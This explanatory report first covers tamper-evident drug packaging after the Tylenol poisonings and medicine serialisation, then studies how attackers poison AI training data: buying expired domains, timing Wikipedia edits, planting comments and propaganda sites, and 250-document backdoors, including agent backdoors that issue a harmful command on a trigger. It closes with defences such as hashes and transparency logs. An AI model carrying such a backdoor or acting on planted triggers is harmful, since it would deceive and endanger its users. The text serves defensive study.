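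### Shareholders, buyers and the market's own remedy

Stock market losses were far larger than any of these packaging costs. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, 1992) found that Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Another 28 drug companies lost an average of $310 million each, about $8.68 billion in all. Their shares fell around the time of the proceedings on the packaging rule, not the poisonings, so the study attributes the losses to regulation.

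It's hard to see how packaging alone could explain a fall of that size. If companies paid the FDA's upper estimate of $40 million a year forever, and investors valued that expense at 20 times the annual amount, the loss would be $800 million. Investors may have thought the FDA's estimate was much too low. They may also have feared lawsuits, weaker sales or further regulation, and all of this news arrived within a few weeks. The study is good evidence that shareholders lost money, but not that seals cost $8.68 billion.

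Of the 40 packaging suppliers that gave Hamm usable replies, 25 expected the rule to increase their sales, and only 11 said they would pass higher costs on to the drug companies.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for free markets, argues that brands would have sealed their packages without any rule. Johnson & Johnson brought Tylenol back with three seals (a glued box, a plastic band around the cap and foil over the mouth of the bottle), and its competitors had to match it. The argument has some support, since the rule required only one such feature, and by 1994 most hard capsules had seals that no rule required. The institute also says that the industry acted before the FDA, whose rule it dates to 1989. But the first rule was already public when the new Tylenol package arrived, about two months after the poisonings by the institute's own account.

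A company has a strong reason to advertise its seals just after a scandal, but in quieter times it can have reason to play them down, because a prominent seal reminds customers of poison. Johnston observes that manufacturers often hide the message in small print or call the device a "freshness seal". Orlowski, Lefebvre and Boman (2022) found in two studies of restaurant deliveries that a tamper-evident seal reduced what people were willing to pay, because it made them less satisfied. Food deliveries are not medicines, but the finding casts doubt on the idea that customers will always reward a visible seal. Packaging World suggested that many non-prescription drugs may now have fewer tamper-evident features than they did in 1985. Competition probably explains much of the rapid change in 1982 and 1983, while the rule set a minimum that remained after the publicity faded.

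### Who was liable when a seal failed

A seal also affects who pays after a poisoning. Johnston thinks that companies often design tamper-evident packaging more to show that they took reasonable care than to detect tampering, which could reduce the damages a jury awards against them. The leading court case suggests that this strategy could work.

Diane Elsroth, 23, died in New York State in February 1986 after taking two Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide. The package had all three of the new seals, and her boyfriend, who opened it, noticed nothing wrong. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling non-prescription capsules within days. Elsroth's family sued the company and the supermarket chain that had sold the bottle.

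In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal judge in New York ruled for the defendants without a trial. The manufacturer had used three protective features when the FDA required one, and the judge accepted that no package could keep out every determined tamperer. A manufacturer therefore had to provide reasonably safe packaging, but not packaging that no criminal could get past. This limit seems sensible, because the opposite rule would have made drug companies insure the public against murder. But the poisoner, who should have paid, was never identified, so the ruling left the loss with a family who could not have protected themselves by looking more carefully.

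Complying with the FDA's rule did not guarantee the same result in every case. Hamm noted that a jury could still decide whether a company had done enough, and that companies would add the price of liability insurance to the price of their medicines. McNeil tried to recover the cost of the 1982 Tylenol recall from its liability insurers, but a federal court in New Jersey ruled against it in 1986. The policies covered what McNeil owed to people who had been harmed, but McNeil had to pay for a recall to prevent further harm.

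### A serial number on every pack

Buyers have to inspect a seal by eye, but they can check a serial number against a record kept elsewhere. In his 2005 interview with Pharma Manufacturing, Johnston suggested giving every bottle its own unpredictable number, which a buyer or pharmacist could check by phone or online. These checks would soon reveal fake and duplicated numbers. He expected most people to ignore the system until a scare made them want it.

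European law now requires pharmacies to do a check of this kind. Under the Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 and detailed rules that took effect in February 2019, most prescription medicines carry a two-dimensional barcode with a unique serial number, which the manufacturer uploads to a shared database. When the pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over, the system checks that the number exists and that no pack with that number has already been dispensed, then marks it as used. In the early months, missing uploads and badly configured scanners, rather than counterfeits, caused many of the alerts.

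Checking the number can expose a counterfeit pack, but not a genuine one whose capsules someone has swapped. European law therefore also requires a device on the pack that shows whether anyone has opened it. Most non-prescription medicines are exempt from both requirements, so the system would not normally cover a product like the Tylenol of 1982.

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 created a more decentralized system. Prescription packs carry serial numbers there too, but no central database holds them. Each manufacturer, wholesaler and pharmacy keeps its own records, exchanges them electronically with its trading partners, and pays for its own part of the system. Pharmacies must investigate suspicious packs, but they don't have to check every pack's number when they sell it.

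In Europe, the directive requires the manufacturers of medicines that carry the safety features to pay for the shared database. Non-profit organisations set up by the industry run it under the supervision of national authorities. Wholesalers and pharmacies pay nothing towards the database, but they have to buy their own scanners and software and spend time scanning each pack.

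## How does poison get into a public corpus, and how much is enough?

Someone who wants to poison training data has to put text or pictures where a dataset builder will copy them. Researchers have studied several ways to do this: taking over expired web addresses, editing Wikipedia at the right moment, commenting on other people's pages, buying advertisements and publishing whole websites. All of these except advertisements could work. In tests, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody has published a comparable test on the much larger leading models.

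Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the 250-document experiments, thinks the exact number of documents matters less to attackers than the difficulty of getting them into a training set.

### Taking over an address that a dataset still lists

Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack in which an address in an image dataset gives developers a different picture from the one the maintainer saw. The easiest method is to take over an expired domain. When the holder of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can register it and decide what to serve at every address under it, including those that a dataset still lists.

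In 2022 the researchers looked up all the domains in ten datasets. The share of pictures on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in one of the newest to 6.48% in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010. Not all of these domains were for sale, but at 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the pictures in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures.

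A new dataset isn't safe either. COYO-700M came out during the research, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

The swap affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message and kept a log. They counted a download only if requests from a single internet address covered at least 90% of the listed pictures on those domains. Even by this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

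They also tested the effect of swapping pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total), kept the original captions and trained a model that matches pictures with words. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases. When the aim was to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture as indecent, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

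Buying expired domains matters less for language models. FineWeb and similar corpora contain the text itself, so a developer who downloads them never goes back to the original websites. The buyer of an expired domain can still publish new text there and wait for the next crawl, but that is much like starting a new website, though the old domain may have a better reputation.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

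In what Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning, a vandal changes an article just before Wikipedia copies it into a snapshot. The vandal has to time the change well, because editors may undo it before the copy is made. But the English Wikipedia produced its snapshots on fixed dates and copied articles in a known order. The researchers found that an outsider could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when a given article would be copied.

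They then looked at 18 months of edits to see how long vandalism lasted. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. After accounting for uncertainty about timing, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. This is much lower than 32% because an edit made too late misses the snapshot, an edit made early gives editors more time to revert it, and the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about both.

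At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 250 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits. Wikipedia would very probably notice and block the accounts, and Carlini and colleagues accept that bans and limits on editing would stop an attacker from poisoning anywhere near 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. A handful of edits to neglected articles is a more realistic threat.

Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the median success rate was 8.2%. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when each article will be copied. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. The researchers estimated these figures from past records and did not edit any articles. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random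 order or by holding back each snapshot until editors have had time to repair it.

### Commenting on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web. They looked at comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. For each page an attacker might try, they estimated an inclusion probability, the chance that the planted text ends up in the final corpus. It is the product of three numbers:

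- **The page takes comments: 3.4%.** The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.
- **The comment survives text extraction: 71.9%.** They replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own text, about 37 words long on average, and ran the software that Dolma 3 uses to separate text from page code.
- **The page survives curation: 5.5%.** Of the pages that reached each step, 28.8% passed the rules of thumb about length, repetition and so on, 40.4% passed the English filter, and 47.1% passed the quality filter. Multiplying these gives 5.5%.

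So the inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

That sounds tiny, but if someone commented on every page that allowed it, the poisoned share would be about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. For their target, Graf and colleagues took the 250 documents that Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, had found sufficient for a backdoor. Reaching it would take

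250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

Each attempt here is one page, and about 97% of pages have no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would succeed about 4% of the time (0.719 × 0.055) and would need to post only about 6,300 comments, fewer than spammers routinely post.

Other factors make the attack harder than the estimate suggests. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. Many sites also hold comments for approval or run spam filters, neither of which shows up in a saved copy of a page. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on websites they had set up on their own machines, because a live experiment could have harmed real sites. Their calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears.

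The 5.5% is specific to Dolma 3's filters. Other pipelines could give a very different figure, since results from C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline differed widely on the same technical documents in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The wording of the comment seems to matter little. Pages with their original comments passed curation 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model rewrite false claims over several rounds, telling it which versions had got through, but survival didn't improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score the whole page, and a short comment hardly changes the score of a long article. That limits what an attacker can gain from better wording, but it also means the filters provide little protection against a planted comment on a good page.

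### Why advertisements don't work

The text of advertisements bought through automated exchanges hardly ever reaches a corpus, although advertising looks like an even easier route for poison. An advertiser can use an exchange to buy space on thousands of websites, and the site owners don't approve each advertisement.

When a website uses such an exchange, its server sends out a page with an empty box and a short program. The visitor's browser runs the program, which holds an auction for the space and fetches the winning advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running any programs, so the box stays empty. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's files. Of these, 93% were empty, nearly all the rest were unclassifiable, and none contained a text advertisement.

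Some crawlers do run the programs, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that behaves like a browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them loaded the advertisement as a separate page inside a frame, which browsers seal off from the page around it. Another 5.6% put text directly on the page, but the researchers checked it by hand and found only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code.

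Advertising networks use frames for their own security, not as a defence against poisoning, and a different design could let poison into the corpus through advertisements. The study also left out paid articles and other advertising that a publisher places directly on the page.

A Chinese influence operation seems to have run into the same obstacle by accident. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, looked for websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Common Crawl had visited many of them, but the pages depended on programs to load their articles, and the articles were missing from the copies that DFRLab checked. Press releases on the same network didn't have this problem. Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, could recite one almost word for word, in which a Chinese state broadcaster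 announced a documentary about the Iraq War.

### Publishing pages in bulk

The remaining route needs no access to anyone else's site, because an attacker can publish his own pages and wait for crawlers to collect them. Some opponents of AI also use this route, offering tools that feed crawlers useless or misleading text. The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, written for the ratings company NewsGuard, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

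That is an odd amount of work if the intended readers are human. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network's real audience was language models, and called the practice "LLM grooming". There is better evidence that other Russian operators have had this aim. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports on a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. The documents include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and intended to influence both search engines and chatbots. The firm also planned imitations of Wikipedia, and at least three existed before their hosting company blocked them.

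Whether any of this works is disputed. Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda* gives a fuller breakdown: 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. It put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, four times each from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. Almost all the citations came from questions about obscure details that only Pravda sites had covered. The audit therefore attributes the problem to "data voids", topics with so few good sources that a chatbot finds only bad ones.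 It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately asked about topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the relevant answers. So a chatbot that is reliable on well-covered news can be very unreliable on a subject that only propagandists have written about. "Grooming" and "data voids" are also less opposed than the audit's title suggests, because a propagandist can find a void, or create one by inventing a story, and then fill it.

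But these results are weak evidence about training data, because the chatbots could search the web while answering and the false claims could have come from that search. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves refer to chatbots' "retrieved data". The difference matters because a company can block a website from its search results in an afternoon, whereas removing something a model has learnt may require retraining it.

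DFRLab found that Common Crawl's archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny fraction of the archive, but it shows that the network's material now reaches a source many dataset builders start from.

DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued it correctly. This couldn't show whether a model had learnt the Pravda pages, because Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before most of them existed. Results for older propaganda were mixed. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from another Russian site, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages the same year. Meta's own filters may have removed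 those pages, or the model may have trained on them once without memorising them.

DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is too confident, given how little the 10,000 pages seem to have done. Developers can also exclude the known sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for 34 European languages, reports that its developers used a blocklist to remove the Pravda network's domains. A blocklist only covers publishers that somebody has already identified, so it fails when the propagandist moves to an unlisted domain.

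### How many documents it takes

Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Until recently, most researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data. That would make large models safer, because 0.1% of an enormous corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

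The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments) for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places. They trained 72 models in total, including variations and repeats.

The backdoor was harmless. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A model that had learnt the backdoor would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce nonsense. The researchers measured how unpredictable the text became, and treated a rise of 50 points on their scale as a visible breakdown.

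With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it worked in models of every size, and the rise was over 200 points by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. The smallest model needed about the same number, although it was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

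Researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned documents in a larger training set. It probably also helps that the trigger appears nowhere else, so no clean text contradicts the poisoned documents. If the pattern continues, larger training sets will make an attacker's job easier, because there will be more places to plant the same 250 documents.

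An attacker might need more than 250 comments, because the documents in these experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of the length that Graf and colleagues used is about 50. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, matching those documents would take about 8,400 comments in the corpus, and an attacker would have to post over 200,000 to get that many in. Nobody knows whether the total amount matters, because Souly and colleagues didn't vary the length of their documents in this way.

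Gibberish is also unlikely to get through curation. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this on several kinds of planted text, 1.2% of the gibberish survived, compared with 65% of the claims that one company was better than another.

One reason opinions like these need more poison than a backdoor is that the training data is full of other text about the same companies. Still, Graf's results suggest that the absolute amount of poison matters here too. The 65-million-parameter model, with 0.01% poison, and the 709-million-parameter model, with 0.001%, each trained on just under 300,000 poisoned tokens. The larger model trained on about eleven times as much text overall, yet the poison shifted its preferences by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the smaller one.

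### What later training does to the poison

Before releasing a model trained on web data, developers train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen data, first to follow instructions. A backdoor that disappears at this stage would do little harm.

Souly and colleagues tested only part of this. In a separate experiment, they trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean web text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and did not derive a general rule from them. They also did not give their models the kind of instruction and safety training that a commercial model gets.

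Graf and colleagues did include instruction tuning. They trained five models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, and checked how often each preferred a statement praising the promoted company to the same statement with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%. For the largest model, with 0.1% of its training text poisoned, the scores were:

| | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
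|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 52.5% | 71.5% | 19.0 points |
| After instruction tuning | 51.3% | 54.0% | about 2.6 points |

Only about 14% of the effect was left. The 709-million-parameter model kept 4%, and the smallest model kept about 40%. At lower doses, the two largest models kept between 14% and 21%. With only 20 test pairs for each rivalry, a difference of two or three points could well be noise, so possibly none of the effect was left.

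These results are encouraging for anyone worried about propaganda, and the largest dose, 0.1%, was unrealistically high. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose amounts to 52 million tokens, or roughly a million comments. But the later training was clean and fairly simple, and larger models might behave differently.

Backdoors may be more persistent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the web text from the first stage of training and used clean data for all later stages, including instruction tuning. The resulting models were agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make them issue a harmful command when given the trigger.

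The researchers gave each model 32 tries at every test task and counted a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. With 0.1% poison and the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13% of tasks for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. With the other trigger, it succeeded on only about 10% of tasks even in the largest model. Because each task allowed 32 tries, these rates are higher than the risk on any single try, though an agent that many people use will get many tries.

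The poison's remaining effect after later training grew with model size in this study but mostly shrank in Graf's, probably because the two studies planted different things. A preference for Citroën affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning also changes. A backdoor does nothing unless its trigger appears, and clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model has no occasion to unlearn the backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, which would give a developer no reason to look further.

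Later training can even make a backdoor worse. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor that almost never activated became stronger when researchers further trained the model by rewarding good results, even though nothing in that training was malicious. They planted the backdoor through instruction data rather than web text, but they argue that its origin shouldn't matter.

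### What this says about leading models

Neither Souly and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues show whether 250 web pages could compromise a leading commercial model. The largest model in either study had 13 billion parameters. The version of Llama 3.1 that DFRLab tested in 2026 has 405 billion, and DFRLab described it as roughly two generations old. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the fixed number holds for larger models, or for more harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish.

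The companies run their own crawlers and filters and publish little about either, so their inclusion probability could be well above or below 0.13%. Their filters may also remove planted text that Dolma 3's would keep. Settling the matter would require poisoning a full-size model and then giving it a full course of later training. Only a few companies could afford that experiment, and none has published one.

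Given the 250-document result, a large corpus no longer looks to me like protection in itself. The figure shouldn't serve as a safety threshold, because an attack could succeed with fewer poisoned documents or fail with more.

### Which routes leave a change to detect

Attacks through expired domains and Wikipedia edits both alter data that someone had already vouched for. Poisoned comments are less clear-cut, but they belong with material poisoned at the source, as do pages that a propagandist publishes on his own site. A comment does change a page whose article the site's owner may stand behind, so captures from before and after the comment would differ. But an honest comment would change the page in the same way, and nobody had vouched for an earlier version of the comment itself.

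| Route | Who had vouched for the data? | Altered after vouching or poisoned at the source? | Does it reach a corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over an expired domain in an image list | The maintainer, who saw the original picture | Altered after vouching | Yes, for anyone who downloads the pictures later without checking them |
| Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot | The editors, who had accepted the earlier version | Altered after vouching, but before the snapshot existed | Yes, for an estimated 6.5% of edits |
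| Commenting on other people's pages | Nobody, unless the site owner approves comments | Poisoned at the source | Yes, for an estimated 0.13% of all pages tried, or 4% of those with comments |
| Buying advertisements through an exchange | Nobody | It would be poisoned at the source | No, because crawlers don't capture the text |
| Publishing one's own pages in bulk | Nobody | Poisoned at the source | They reach Common Crawl; later filters may remove them |

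## Can fingerprints and public logs show that a dataset was altered?

Hashes can show that someone changed a dataset after its maintainer recorded them, and a public log can show whether everyone received the same version. Both techniques are old and work for billions of pages, but in practice the protection is patchy. Several large image datasets now come with hashes, but the usual download tool doesn't check them unless the user turns that option on. Common Crawl records a hash for every page, but it uses a hash function that cryptographers broke in 2017.

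### A hash beside every address

The maintainer of a list of image URLs can protect it by adding a column with the SHA-256 hash of each picture as the maintainer first saw it. A developer's software then discards any picture that doesn't match its hash, so someone who buys an expired domain on the list can remove pictures from the dataset but can't substitute others.

A hash can reveal changes only to the data it covers. LAION, a non-profit that compiles lists of captioned pictures, released a version of its five-billion-picture list with hashes of each address and caption. Carlini and colleagues point out that these hashes don't protect the pictures themselves, which are what the buyer of a domain can change. A hash also can't reveal changes made before it was computed. If it is made a year after a list came out, it records whatever was at the address that day, including any picture that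 had already been swapped in. The researchers published their own hashes for datasets of which they held original or nearly original copies.

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study added SHA-256 hashes of the images: Google's CC3M and CC12M, and four LAION datasets, including LAION-400M. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

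The researchers also added an option to check SHA-256 hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to the domains they had bought. Its page on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, lists the check as off by default. The program still calculates and saves a SHA-256 hash of every picture, but it compares that hash with the published one only if the user names the column containing the published hashes. A developer who left the check off can compare the two sets of hashes later without downloading anything again. According to the page, the check is an option for people who want to be "extra safe", and some of the pictures it rejects "are actually still good". The page's sample command uses MD5, a hash function even older and weaker than SHA-1.

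One reason for the default is that most of the CC3M pictures still online in 2023 no longer matched their original hashes. Newer lists also change quickly. In LAION-400M, 183 million of about 408 million pictures had changed within nine months of the list's release, even by a looser test that uses a model to compare how the pictures look. The NSA and its partners advise curators to download their own lists again periodically and to remove or review anything that has changed. At ten seconds a picture, one person would need about 250 working years to review 183 million pictures, so in practice a curator could only remove them or have software review them.

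A perceptual hash is a fingerprint designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, and COYO-700M includes such hashes. This tolerance also lets an attacker adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

As a more promising compromise, a downloader could accept a changed picture from a domain's original owner and reject one from a new owner. The researchers did not propose this as a defence, but they used a similar test to search for past attacks. In CC3M they looked for domains that served changed pictures and also appeared to have a new owner, leaving out domains with ten pictures or fewer. Only three domains met both conditions, and none was malicious. One belonged to a speculator who served advertisements in place of the pictures, and the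 other two had briefly lapsed without changing hands. This defence would miss an attacker who broke into a website or had owned it all along.

### Giving editors time to undo vandalism

Hashing a Wikipedia snapshot doesn't expose vandalism already in it, so Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes under which a bad edit would have to survive longer to reach the snapshot.

One is to copy the articles in random order. A snapshot of the English Wikipedia took nearly a day, and editors needed an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism. If an article's turn could come at any time in 24 hours, the chance that it would come while a typical bad edit was still there would be

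2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

Random order would cut a vandal's success by a factor of about three, so the researchers' figure of 89.5% of articles protected is a smaller improvement than it sounds. Under the fixed order they observed, a vandal could time an edit to within about an hour, and only roughly a third of bad edits lasted that long. The reduction would be smaller if the vandal kept restoring the edit from new accounts.

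The other change is for Wikipedia to hold the copy of its articles for a day and then apply the corrections that editors had made in the meantime. In the past, editors have undone 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that remains would fall from a half to a tenth. Wikipedia would have to apply corrections only from trusted editors, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. This looks like the better of the two changes, since a day's delay hardly matters to someone training a model, but Wikipedia could do both.

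Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Neither change would do much for neglected articles or languages with few editors, and neither would catch an edit subtle enough to get past a careful editor.

### One fingerprint for three billion pages

A list of SHA-256 hashes for 3 billion pages takes up 96 gigabytes, at 32 bytes per hash. That is a lot to publish somewhere safe, or to download just to check one page. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, reduces the whole list to a single hash.

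Four pieces of a pharmacist's advice are enough to show how it works, with the toy fingerprint that adds up the letters of each text:

| Record | Text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take with milk | 142 |
| 2 | take with food | 137 |
| 3 | take with water | 164 |
| 4 | take with bread | 127 |

Then combine the fingerprints in pairs. The toy rule is to multiply the left one by 3, add the right one and keep the last three digits:

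- Records 1 and 2: 3 × 142 + 137 = 563
- Records 3 and 4: 3 × 164 + 127 = 619
- The two pairs: 3 × 563 + 619 = 2,308, which leaves 308

The final number, 308, is the root of the tree, and the pharmacist publishes only that. To prove later that record 3 belongs to her list, she hands over its text and two numbers, 127 and 563. A customer calculates 164 from the text, combines it with 127 to get 619, then combines 563 with 619 to get 308. He doesn't need to see the other three records. If someone has changed "water" to "wine", the customer gets 148, then 571, then 260, which doesn't match the published 308.

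A real tree uses a function such as SHA-256 at every step instead of these toy rules.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Four records need two hashes and eight need three. Since 2³¹ is about 2.15 billion and 2³² about 4.29 billion, a tree of 3 billion pages needs 32:

32 hashes × 32 bytes = 1,024 bytes, or about 1 kilobyte.

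The October 2026 crawl, which Common Crawl puts at 2.16 billion pages, is just over 2³¹ and would also need 32.

A hash tree also helps locate a change. Someone with two versions of a dataset can compare the roots, then the halves, then the quarters of whichever half differs, and so on, reaching a single altered record in 32 steps. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) arranges the tree to follow the layout of the data. For a table, each column gets its own branch, so a failed check points to a column and row instead of a position in the file.

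A trainer can publish the root without publishing the data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which is about how to value the documents that a model learns from, proposes that the trainer publish a root for the whole dataset and prove on request that a given document was in it. The paper states that this establishes the integrity of the record but does not prove that the training was done correctly. For example, a company could publish the root of a clean dataset and train on different data.

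### Making a curator show everyone the same data

All these checks compare data with a published hash or root, so someone who controls what gets published can defeat them. The hash lists that Carlini and colleagues proposed work only if the maintainers are honest and nobody has broken into their systems. An intruder could leave the public list unchanged but send one chosen developer a different list, with poisoned images and matching hashes, and all of that developer's checks would pass.

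Web browsers had a similar problem with certificates, which are signed statements linking a website to its public key. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created a false one for Google's websites, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Google had no public list where it could have spotted the false certificate. Companies that issue certificates now enter them in transparency logs, and the main browsers reject any certificate that lacks evidence of an entry. Website owners can check the logs for certificates they didn't request. Some software projects use similar logs so that developers can check that a package they download is the same one everyone else gets.

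A transparency log is a hash tree that grows only at one end. The operator regularly signs and publishes the latest root, and must be able to prove that each new root contains everything under the old one. Suppose the pharmacist adds "take with jam" (121) and "take with tea" (123), which combine to give 486. Her new root is 3 × 308 + 486 = 1,410, which leaves 410. A customer who kept the old root, 308, needs only 486 to work out the new root and confirm that the first four records are unchanged. If she had rewritten one of them, she could not have got from 308 to her new root.

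A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the public and one for the victim, each internally consistent. Anyone who compares the two can detect this, and two different roots for the same number of records, both signed by the operator, prove that the operator cheated. Some logs also use witnesses, independent organisations that check each new root against the previous one and add their own signatures. The operator would struggle to show a separate log to a user who accepts only roots signed by several witnesses.

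Carlini and colleagues call for a log like this for image lists, covering each address, caption and hash. A curator could still publish a bad list but would have to show it to everyone, including people who look for wrong captions and expired addresses. The researchers also suggest a log for the download software, because a rigged downloader could skip the checks or add other images.

Several recent designs replace the witnesses with a blockchain, a ledger that is hard to rewrite because many computers hold copies of it. In *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), only the root goes on the blockchain, where it takes up a small, fixed amount of space. The full record is stored elsewhere and grows with every event. The tree for tables and models works the same way, although its prototype uses a public test network. Developers still have to check the root on the blockchain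 to get any protection from it.

### Signed records for each processing step

Extraction changes every page, so the hash of the text in a training corpus never matches the hash of the original page. Even if Common Crawl published a correct hash tree for its archive and a dataset builder published another for the finished corpus, neither tree would show that an intruder had inserted documents while the corpus was being built from the archive.

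A signed processing record closes the gap. For each step of the curation pipeline, the party that ran it signs a short statement that lists:

- the root of the data that went in
- the software, its version and its settings
- the root of the data that came out

The output root of one step should be the input root of the next, so a developer can follow the chain from the finished corpus back to the crawl. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system that produces such records automatically. Software at each stage signs a description of the files and what was done to them, then sends it to a transparency log. The log also stores "golden values", the known good hashes of a producer's files and of the computer systems that process them. Each pipeline can have its own tree, with the root of one pipeline built into the root of the next. A model developer's root would then depend on every document in the corpus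 and every page in the crawl, but checking it would not require searching one very large tree.

The NSA and its partners also advise that when someone resizes or crops a picture for permanent use, the new version should be a separate entry with a note of the change. They advise developers to verify the database's certificate at the start of every training run and to abort the run if the check fails.

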